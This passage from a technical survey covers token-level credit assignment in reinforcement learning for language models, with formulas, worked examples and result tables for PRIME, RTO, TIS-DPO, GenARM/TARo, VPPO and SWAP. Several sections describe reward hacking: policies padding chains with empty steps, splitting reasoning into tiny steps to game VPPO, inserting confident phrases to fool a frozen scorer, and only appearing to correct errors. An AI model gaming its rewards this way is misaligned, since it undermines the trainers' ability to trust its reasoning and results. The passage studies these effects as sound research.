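$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\Big(c_1\hat r_k - c_2\log\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}\Big) + \gamma^{\,T-t}c_3R - B_t.$$

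The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the parts, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The baseline $B_t$ estimates the average reward the policy would have collected. The sum starts at $t$ because a token can't affect earlier rewards.

Suppose a scorer gives the tokens in the wrong solution to the shirt problem their exact advantages, which are 0 for the opening, −0.70 for the 4 and −0.10 for the 34. The table shows the credit each token would get from the final reward, from the forward sum of scores and from its own score, with no discount or penalty.

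| Token | Final reward minus the average | Scores summed from here on | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 in the opening | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| The 4 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.70 |
| The 34 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Summing forward spares the tokens after the mistake, but the correct discount still gets as much blame as the 4.

Without discounting, the forward sum is the response's total score minus the scores of the earlier tokens. Those earlier scores don't depend on which token comes next, so their effect on the update averages out over many samples. The average policy-gradient update is therefore the same however a scorer divides a given total among the tokens. A good division reduces noise, so training needs fewer samples. Clipping, discounting and an inaccurate critic weaken the guarantee that the average update stays the same.

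*PRPO* (2026) gives each token the normalised process score of its own segment, plus the response's final reward relative to its group. Because it leaves out the forward sum, the division of credit affects the average update, and a scorer that flags the wrong segment can push training in the wrong direction. The method also needs a separate 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which lengthened each training step by about 73% in a single run.

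### PRIME and its online scorer

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use log-ratio rewards in reinforcement learning and keep retraining the scorer as the policy changes. Their method, PRIME, learns from outcome labels. The policy and the scorer both start as copies of one fine-tuned model, which also serves as the fixed reference. Each training step then works as follows:

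1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and an automatic checker grades them. A mathematics answer gets 1 or 0, and a program gets the share of tests it passes.
2. A filter removes prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The scorer's log-ratios supply a reward for every token, and a cross-entropy loss trains the scorer to predict the grade from the total.
4. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy.

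At the start, the scorer is identical to the reference model, so every token reward is zero. The advantage of token $t$ in response $i$, out of $n$ responses to the same prompt, is

$$\hat A^i_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T_i}\gamma^{\,k-t}\Big(\hat r^i_k - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\bar r^{\,j}\Big) + R^i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R^j,$$

where $\bar r^{\,j}$ is the average token reward in response $j$. Each response is thus compared only with the others. If three of four answers to the shirt problem are right, the final-reward part is −1 for the wrong answer and +0.33 for each right one. PRIME sets the penalty for leaving the reference model to zero.

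Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The fine-tuned model scored 28.8%. After 240 steps, training on answer checks alone raised this to 36.9%, while PRIME raised it to 41.0%. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. It needed only 40% as many steps as training on answer checks alone to reach the same training reward. Each step took 28% longer according to their timings, so PRIME was about twice as fast. It also improved results with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO, and stayed 3.7 points ahead in a longer run.

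One of their ablations complicates the explanation that these gains come from finer credit. They compared using the log-ratios as rewards with using the running total $q(s_t)$ as a baseline, and the reward version did much better. With no discount, the two advantages are

$$\text{as rewards: } R + r(y) - q(s_t), \qquad \text{as a baseline: } R - q(s_t),$$

where $r(y)$ is the scorer's total for the response. They differ only by $r(y)$, which every token in the response shares. So the benefit in this comparison came from adding a learned score for the whole response. That score can separate answers that the checker grades alike, for instance by ranking one correct solution above another.

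### Reinforced Token Optimization and preference labels

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, tested more directly whether it matters where a response's reward falls. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), learns from preference labels. It first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO on a policy that gets this reward for each token:

$$c_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - c_2\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

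The last token also receives the score of an ordinary reward model. Without that score, and with $c_1 = c_2$, the best policy would be the DPO model, so PPO could at best reproduce a model the developer already had. Zhong and colleagues say the score also keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

Llama 3 8B was trained on UltraFeedback preferences and tested on chat. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled win rates on Arena-Hard.

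| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO, reward at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO, DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Moving the rewards to the last token leaves the total for every response unchanged, but it lowered the score by 5.9 points on one test and 7.2 on the other. The method in the last row keeps the DPO rewards at each token but subtracts their sum at the end, so the total comes only from the ordinary reward model. This is potential-based shaping, with the running DPO total as the potential of an unfinished response. The trained policy was nearly as good as RTO's or slightly better.

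These results show that the timing of rewards can greatly affect how well PPO works, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. A likely reason is PPO's critic. In DeepSeek's experiments, PPO with a final reward did much better once it stopped relying on the critic's predictions, so that change alone might provide part of RTO's gain.

RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO combined a DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter reward model.

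Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the saving. They prove that a learner given the true reward of every token may need far fewer tries to find the best response than one given only each response's total reward. In their small example, with two possible tokens at each of three positions, it takes at most four tries instead of eight. But preference labels don't provide true token rewards, so the proof doesn't cover rewards estimated with DPO.

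### How adding up scores rewards padding

A scorer can rate every step sensibly and still encourage padding if training adds the ratings together. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to a useful step and 0.8 to a correct but empty one, such as "we now have the reduced price". A chain that solves the problem in three useful steps gets a total of 2.7, while a chain that adds ten empty steps to those three gets 10.7.

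| Chain | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Three useful and ten empty steps | 10.7 | 0.82 | 0.8 |

The sum makes padding almost four times as valuable as solving the problem directly. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids this in principle, since an empty step scores zero. In practice, errors in the scores also add up. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of post-training that a model can exploit steps whose scores are mistakenly high.

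PURE, a 2025 method that their survey describes, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the process return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min_k r_k & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Extra steps can no longer raise the return above the score of the worst useful step. PURE combines these returns with the reward for the final answer.

The minimum rule has drawbacks for long reasoning. Suppose a chain calculates the discount correctly, writes the wrong tax and then corrects it, and these steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The correct discount gets a return of only 0.1 because it comes before the mistake. The correction gets nothing from these scores, so only the final reward can give it credit.

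The scorer can also wrongly give low scores to sound steps. If each sound step independently has a 2% chance of this error, a flawless chain of three steps has a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a flawless chain of 100 steps has an 87% chance. Training could therefore push the policy to write fewer steps, even on problems that need them.

PRIME's log-ratios can be negative, so extra tokens don't automatically add reward, but its baseline still makes the advantage depend on length. The formula subtracts the other responses' average token reward from every token. If that average is 0.004, adding 100 tokens that score zero lowers the advantage of the response's opening tokens by 0.4. If the other responses mostly failed, their average is probably negative, and at −0.004 the same 100 tokens would raise the advantage by 0.4. For comparison, the final reward ranges from 0 to 1.

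### When the policy moves away from the scorer

A scorer learns from one set of responses, but training changes the policy, so its later responses differ from that set. Cui and colleagues tested how this affects a scorer's accuracy, measured by how often it ranks a right answer from the current policy above a wrong one. They first trained a scorer on 500,000 additional solutions by Llama and Qwen models. When they kept it frozen, its accuracy started high but fell steadily during the policy's training. Scorers that they updated on the policy's own responses became more accurate.

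The scorer with no such preparation trained the best policy, even though it started by scoring every token zero. Cui and colleagues suspect it benefited from learning only from the current policy's responses. So a scorer's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its usefulness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate scorers by the policies they train.

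*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) limits the drift instead. It trains the policy in rounds, with a new scorer for each, and penalises distance from the previous round's policy. Since that policy generated the scorer's training data, the penalty keeps new responses close to those the scorer was trained on.

Updating the scorer online corrects mistakes that the labels reveal. Suppose a frozen scorer gives high rewards to phrases such as "this is clearly correct", and the policy starts adding them throughout its reasoning chains. Many of those chains will end in wrong answers, and an updated scorer will learn to rate the phrases lower. PRIME's results support the narrower claim that retraining keeps the scorer accurate about final answers.

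Retraining on fresh labels can't correct errors in those labels. A shirt solution in which two mistakes cancel is still labeled 1, and retraining on more such chains makes the scorer rate them highly. A fresh label also doesn't show which token was responsible for the result. Retraining can cause problems of its own, as it did for IPVRM until its developers corrected for easy prompts.

The greatest obstacle to using preference labels is getting enough of them. PRIME trained for 592 steps with 1,024 responses per step, which required about 606,000 automatically graded responses. Letters of condolence have no automatic check for correctness, so someone would have to compare new drafts throughout training. A language model could judge the drafts instead, but the scorer would then learn the judge's errors.

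*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) shows how preferences could fit into such a loop. It applies the DPO loss to pairs of complete attempts at the same task and uses the most recent policy as the reference model. A step's score then measures how the scorer's probabilities differ from those of the policy that just acted. Unlike PRIME, the method doesn't need each attempt to be marked right or wrong, a requirement the paper describes as a limitation, but it still needs new comparisons.

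### Weighting tokens in a preference pair

Token scores can also enter DPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs and so avoids the cost of generating new responses. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, give every token a weight based on its estimated reward:

$$w_t = k\exp\Big(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_+(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_-(a_t\mid s_t)},\,L,\,U\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\pi_+$ is a model that favours good tokens, $\pi_-$ is one that favours bad tokens, and the clamp keeps their log-ratio between $L$ and $U$. The constant $\mu$ is positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one. Take $k = 1$. In the preferred response, with $\mu = 1$, a correct 3 with probability 0.9 under $\pi_+$ and 0.6 under $\pi_-$ gets a weight of 1.5. In the rejected response, with $\mu = -1$, a wrong 4 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 gets a weight of 4, so training focuses more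 on making it less likely. These weights multiply the token terms in TDPO's loss.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to get the two models: giving one model opposite prompts, fine-tuning separate models on preferred and rejected responses, and running DPO once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The pair of DPO runs worked best. They report that the weighted method beat other preference methods on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation.

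A simpler approach is to discard most of the tokens. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small DPO model on part of the data and score each token by its log-ratio, $\log(\pi_{\text{small}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Their method, SePO, then trains the main model to make the highest-scoring tokens in the preferred response more likely than the lowest-scoring tokens in the rejected one. SePO outperformed competing methods while training on only 30% of the tokens, and the scorer could guide models up to 16.8 times its size. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 assign token rewards in an instruction-following dataset, and about 36% of the tokens in preferred responses held 80% of the reward, which supports training on a subset.

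Selecting a fixed share of tokens is crude for reasoning. In a 1,000-token solution with one decisive error, SePO would still train on 300 tokens, and it might leave out the error if the scorer didn't detect it.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, adjust how far each token may move from the reference model. They replace DPO's constant $b$ with $b\,f(\hat r_t)$, where $f$ is a positive function of an estimated token reward, which gives

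$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\exp\Big(\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{b\,f(\hat r_t)}\Big).$$

If $b = 0.1$ and a token's true reward is 0.1, the exponential multiplies its weight by 2.7 when $f = 1$ but only by 1.6 when $f = 2$. In practice, Zhu and colleagues take $\hat r_t$ from the log-ratios of a DPO model. They report gains of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard over the best competing method. All three benchmarks test instruction following.

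In ordinary DPO, tokens in a shared opening cancel exactly, a useful property that weighting and selection lose. With the TIS-DPO weights above, a token in the shared opening might get a weight of 1.2 in the preferred response and 0.83 in the rejected one. Training then makes the token more likely, even though the preference label gives no evidence about a token that both responses contain. SePO can also prevent the cancellation by selecting a shared token in only one response. This can add useful information if the token-reward estimates are good, but the preference label can't correct bad estimates.

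### Steering a frozen model as it writes

A scorer can also guide a model's output without changing the model's weights. GenARM, a 2024 method, trains a second language model on preference pairs so that the log-probabilities it assigns to a response's tokens add up to the response's score. During generation, GenARM combines this reward model's next-token predictions with those of the frozen base model. It can score the next token from the partial response, whereas some earlier methods had to finish the response first.

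Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, adapt this idea to mathematics. They train the reward model on Step-DPO's pairs, which compare single steps instead of whole responses. A small network called a router then decides how much influence the reward model has at each token:

$$z_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,z^{\text{base}}_t + \alpha_t\,z^{\text{reward}}_t.$$

The $z$ terms are the models' logits for every possible next token, and $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the base model gives the 3 a probability of 0.80 and the 4 a probability of 0.20, while the reward model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the combined probability of the 3 is about 0.93. The router learns its weights by predicting the next token of good reference answers in mathematics and general chat.

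Rai and colleagues compared this with GenARM's rule, using the same reward model and a fixed weight of 0.5. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems and on MedXpertQA's medical questions, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Model | MATH | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 13.0% | 17.3% |
| Its reward model alone | 47.2% | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| GenARM's rule | 49.2% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
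| TARo | 54.4% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.8% | 11.8% | 33.6% |
| Its reward model alone | 24.2% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| GenARM's rule | 56.4% | 9.8% | 18.9% |
| TARo | 64.8% | 9.8% | 21.6% |

The 22-point gain for Llama on MATH overstates what the preference labels contributed. The reward model started as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and solves 47.2% of the problems alone, so much of the gain may come from combining Llama with a model that is better at math. The Qwen result is more informative because the reward model there solves only 24.2% of the problems, yet it still helped a model that solves many more. But that gain is 4 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 2. Qwen also lost 12 points on AlpacaEval, so the router didn't always ignore the reward model when it should have.

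Reinforcement learning uses the reward model only during training, whereas guided generation runs it at every token. Running an 8-billion-parameter reward model beside a base model of the same size roughly doubles the computation per token, and the small Qwen reward model adds about a sixth. The two models must also share a vocabulary, and Rai and colleagues train a separate reward model for each model family. The trained router can work with a larger base model without retraining. Rai and colleagues limited MATH answers to 2,048 tokens, far shorter than many current reasoning chains.

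### Training a judge to reason from preferences

Preference labels can also train written reasoning without any token scores. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, in its March 2026 revision, does this for a judge that writes a chain of thought about each response before rating it. After the judge has written its thoughts $o$ about response $y$, the method asks whether the response is good and reads off the probability of "Yes". The response's overall rating is the average over possible thoughts, and the ratings predict the preference:

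$$p_y = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[p(\text{Yes}\mid y,o)\big], \qquad P(A\succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log p_y$ as the score. The label doesn't reveal which thoughts led a person to prefer $A$, so training has to consider several possibilities. When $A$ is the preferred response, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{p_B}{p_A+p_B}\big(\nabla\log p_A - \nabla\log p_B\big).$$

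The fraction is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong preference, so pairs it gets wrong have more influence. If the ratings are 0.6 for $A$ and 0.3 for $B$, the fraction is one third, and if they are reversed, it is two thirds. Within each response, the method divides the update among four sampled thoughts in proportion to the "Yes" probability each produced. If those probabilities for $A$ are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first thought gets 37.5% of the update and the last gets 12.5%. For the rejected response, the same rule makes the thoughts that led to "Yes" less likely.

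The experiments measured how often the judge agreed with held-out preferences. These results are for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Judge | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| With thoughts written before training | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| The same without the weight on wrong predictions | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |

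Learning to write better thoughts helped most in mathematics, by 4.4 points over the ordinary model. The gain on dialogue was within the standard error of about 1.4 points. Using GRPO to reward the judge whenever it picks the preferred response worked much worse. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that approach reached 53.7% on mathematics, compared with 85.4% for Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization.

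The method still gives every token in a thought the same credit, so it doesn't identify which token in the judge's own reasoning was responsible for the result. The thoughts in these experiments were at most 1,000 tokens long, which keeps the harm from sharing credit fairly small.

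## Whether the scores work on long chains that backtrack

Researchers trained and tested most of the scorers described so far on short solutions that go from question to answer without backtracking. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write chains of thousands of tokens in which they try an approach, abandon it and return to earlier steps. There is less evidence about scoring these chains, and none of the methods introduced below learns from preference pairs. Their labels come from checked answers, reference solutions or language models acting as judges.

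### What counts as an error after a repair

Suppose a chain for the shirt problem contains "the tax is 4", then "wait, the tax is 10% of 30, which is 3", and ends with the answer 33. Whether it contains an error depends on what we ask at each point. The last column uses the chances of success assumed earlier.

| Latest text | Is this step correct? | Has the chain made an error? | Does its current working contain one? | Chance of success |
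|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the tax is 4" | No | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |
| "wait, … which is 3" | Yes | Yes | No | 0.98 |
| "the customer pays 33" | Yes | Yes | No | 1.00 |

A test that only requires finding the first wrong step covers the first row but not the other two. Jia and colleagues' weakest-link method breaks down when a chain repairs a mistake, and they propose judging the current working instead. They define the working as a graph that links each stated result to the results it came from. The model can add, change or delete entries as it reasons, so replacing the 4 with a 3 removes the error from the graph.

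A step's expected final reward can also differ from its correctness. A wrong step can have a high expected reward if the continuation policy usually repairs the mistake. The expected reward can also be low for a correct step, if that step leads into a part of the problem that the policy usually gets wrong.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these repairs distort labels from sampled continuations. They compared human step labels with hard labels, which mark a step correct if at least one continuation from it succeeds. They then used a language model to find continuations that succeeded by explicitly revising the step, and counted those as failures. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations, this correction raised the hard labels' F1 score from 0.52 to 0.69 and their accuracy from 61% to 68%. Repairs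 therefore explain part of the disagreement with the human labels, but nearly a third of the corrected labels were still wrong.

Better step labels also helped less with choosing answers than with finding errors. The full method of Xie and colleagues, which also revises labels that strongly conflict with the scorer's predictions, raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 57.4. When the scorer was used to choose among eight solutions, the method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from a simple majority vote.

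Existing scorers often reject chains in which a mistake is made and then fixed. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Every step was correct in one set, while the solutions in the other contained mistakes that were later fixed. The table shows how often three scorers judged the solutions correct.

| Scorer | No errors | Repaired errors |
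|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

A scorer that checks whether every step is correct should reject the second set. But using that scorer to choose answers or train a model would discourage repairs.

Yang and colleagues therefore changed the labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, while a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. A language model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training samples for a 7-billion-parameter scorer. This scorer reached 81.6% accuracy when used to choose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the next best scorer reached 77.8%. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, it only tied with Math-Shepherd, at 26.7%.

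Labels from sampled continuations also depend on the model that generates them. In the same study, two models of similar size gave the same label to only 79% of steps and agreed less often on solutions with more steps. Labelling about a million steps this way took roughly 23,000 hours of computation on A100 processors.

### Finding errors among thousands of tokens

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a test for longer chains. It contains 1,236 chains from reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 divided the chains into sections by subtask, about 16 per chain. Annotators with graduate degrees then marked whether each section contained an error, whether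 it was useful, and whether it changed strategy or reflected on earlier work.

The task is to find every section that contains an error. A process reward model flags a section if the section's score is more than one standard deviation below that model's average. Language models acting as critics read the whole chain and list the faulty sections. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over chains.

| Judge | Type | F1 |
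|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 26.4 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 2.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 28.4 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 19.9 |

The fixed cutoff understates how well the process reward models compare sections of the same chain. The section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest in a chain contained an error 49% of the time. This is still far from reliable, especially as He and colleagues selected chains that were likely to contain errors.

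The critics did worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models' performance varied less with length, probably because they score one section at a time, but it was worse overall. Most judges recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. This matters for long chains, which can follow a bad strategy even when all the arithmetic is correct.

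Much stronger critics now exist, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best ones could do. Tests of dedicated scorers have changed less. Gadetsky and colleagues (2026) still treat finding the first wrong step as the most direct way to evaluate a dedicated scorer.

### ReasonFlux-PRM, a scorer for thinking traces

Reasoning models usually write a long, untidy thinking trace followed by a short, organised response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier scorers struggle with the traces because those scorers were trained on the responses. To test this, they used each of several scorers to choose 1,000 training examples from 59,000 outputs by a Gemini model, then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection. They judged each selection by the trained model's accuracy on MATH problems.

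| How the examples were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 67.8% |
| At random | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.0% |
| The same scorer, reading only the final response | 77.8% |
| By people | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8% |

ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict a score for every step of the trace. The score combines three measures:

- Alignment is the similarity in meaning between a step and the corresponding step of the final response.
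- Quality is GPT-4o's judgement of whether the step is sound and makes progress.
- Coherence measures how well the step fits with the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

A softmax sets the weights, so the highest of the three measures counts most. Suppose the mistaken statement "the tax is 4" scores 0.9 for alignment, because the final response also discusses the tax, 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for coherence. The combined score is 0.60, above the plain average of 0.50, because the low quality score gets the least weight. With a quality score of 0.9, the combined score would be 0.80, so the mistake lowers it by 0.20, which may be less than one would want.

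ReasonFlux-PRM also learns to score the whole output. GPT-4o summarises the output's strategy as a template, another model repeatedly tries to solve the problem by following the template, and the share of correct attempts becomes the target score. This tests the strategy separately from the details of the original trace.

Zou and colleagues then used the scorer in GRPO training. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 89.6% accuracy on MATH problems when trained with answer checks alone, 92.8% with added scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 94.8% with added scores from ReasonFlux-PRM instead. On AIME 2025, it reached 38.3%, 40.8% and 44.2%, respectively. But the method averages the step scores and combines them with the other rewards into one number per response, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. The results therefore support using the scorer to rate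 whole traces, but they don't show whether it would assign credit well within a trace.

### When correct steps don't make a coherent chain

Rewarding correct steps can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less consistent. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Their outcome reward is based on the final answer. They examined the reasoning under four conditions.

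| Training reward | Accuracy | Valid chains | Deviation from reference length, in steps | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33% | 56% | 3.00 | 79% |
| Process only | 64% | 22% | 6.49 | 64% |
| Outcome only | 54% | 40% | 3.64 | 77% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61% | 60% | 3.49 | 84% |

A valid chain has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. The accuracy figures use all 1,319 test questions, but the other measures use only 45, with 15 at each of three difficulty levels. On those 45, process-only training produced about 10 valid chains, compared with 18 for outcome-only training and 27 for the mixture. The gap between 10 and 18 is about two standard errors. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

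In the measurements, process-only training produced fewer valid chains and lengths further from the reference, the opposite of what the abstract claims. Process-only chains also had the smallest share of matching steps, although training rewarded that share, and Palandye and colleagues do not explain why. When GPT-4o classified the errors, it often found contradictions in these chains, while outcome-only chains had more faulty derivations and arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the reward encourages steps that look plausible individually but don't fit together.

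This experiment also used a single process reward for the whole response, so it shows the effect of changing what the reward measures, not of giving each step its own credit. It also limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

### Sparing the sound opening of a failed chain

A chain with a wrong final answer may contain much correct work. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the first 34% of the steps were correct. GRPO penalises these steps as heavily as the error.

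Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a process reward model only to find the first error in a failed solution. It takes the first step that scores below 0.8, then gives half credit to the text before it:

$$c_{i,t} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer is right,}\\ 0.5 & \text{if it is wrong and token } t \text{ comes before the first error,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

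Here $i$ is the response. The advantage is $c_{i,t}$ minus the average credit in the group, where each response counts equally.

Suppose three of four solutions to the shirt problem are right, and the wrong one has a sound opening that takes up 60% of its tokens. The average credit is $(3 + 0.6\times 0.5)/4 = 0.825$, so the opening gets −0.325 and the rest of that solution gets −0.825. The sound opening is still penalized, though less than the error. A variant for stronger models raises such negative values to zero.

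VPPO differs more from GRPO when every solution fails. GRPO then provides no training signal, because all the rewards are equal. If each solution has a sound opening that takes up 34% of its tokens, VPPO gives each token in the openings +0.33 and each later token −0.17.

Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks. The middle row uses Zou and colleagues' rule for combining average step scores with answer checks, but with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer.

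| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer checks only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score mixed in | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Using step scores to locate an error thus worked better than maximising their average. In an early version, the policy still exploited the reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first detected error. Withholding credit from the end of this opening text, over a stretch as long as the prompt, greatly reduced this exploit.

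In a preliminary test on AIME 2025, the model failed 8 of the 30 problems on all 32 attempts but solved them at least once when it continued from the sound opening of a failed attempt. This suggests the openings were worth keeping. However, the model made 32 new attempts from each opening, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of the successes may come from the extra attempts.

VPPO has not solved the repaired-error problem. Its experiments used models with thinking mode turned off and prompted to number their steps. If a chain repaired a mistake but later failed for another reason, VPPO would give no credit to the repair or to any sound work after it.

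### Wandering and needless length

When a model backtracks seems to matter as much as whether it does. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. Isolated repairs early in a chain often went with correct answers, while wrong chains more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. This doesn't show that late backtracking causes failure, since a model that has already gone wrong will probably backtrack more.

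Models sometimes appear to backtrack without changing anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that the reflection after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirms that answer. *FoE* (2026) finds that in later attempts at a problem, refusing to correct an error or only appearing to correct it becomes more common than actually correcting it. A scorer that treats every "wait" the same way would therefore either encourage such text or discourage real corrections, depending on whether it rewards or penalises the word.

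Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure a step's contribution by how much it helps the model predict the correct answer. Their method, SWAP, divides a chain into blocks of roughly equal length. Let $\ell_k$ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives the correct answer immediately after block $k$. The progress reward is

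$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big),$$

so a block earns it only by making the answer more likely than at any earlier point. Chains longer than the median correct response to the same prompt also receive a length penalty. SWAP divides this penalty among the blocks in proportion to $e^{-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours useful blocks.

In the repaired shirt chain, suppose the probability of answering 33 immediately is 0.80 before the tax figure, 0.10 after the mistaken 4 and 0.98 after the correction. The 4 gets no progress reward. The correction gets only $\ln(0.98/0.80)\approx 0.20$, because most of the gain restores what the mistake had lost. If the chain is too long and $\tau = 1$, the block with the mistake takes about 78 times as much of the penalty as the correction. SWAP thus protects useful repairs without giving extra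 reward for making an error and then fixing it. It can still undervalue a block that rules out a bad approach without making the answer immediately more likely.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use a measure that takes less compute and doesn't refer to the correct answer. They take the log-probability of each token when the model wrote it, subtract the average for the response and divide by the standard deviation. In one chain, the word "wait" scored +0.47 at token 54, where it led the model to find a misreading. At token 1,273 it scored −4.13, and the model generated another 700 tokens rechecking a step it had already confirmed.

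The training treats the highest-scoring stretches of text as the core of the reasoning. One version, reward shaping, increases the advantage of core tokens in correct chains and penalises the other tokens when the chain is too long. The table compares reward shaping with SWAP. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Method and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
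|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 53.4% | 9,775 | 3,486 |
| SWAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 66.8% | 8,283 | 4,072 |
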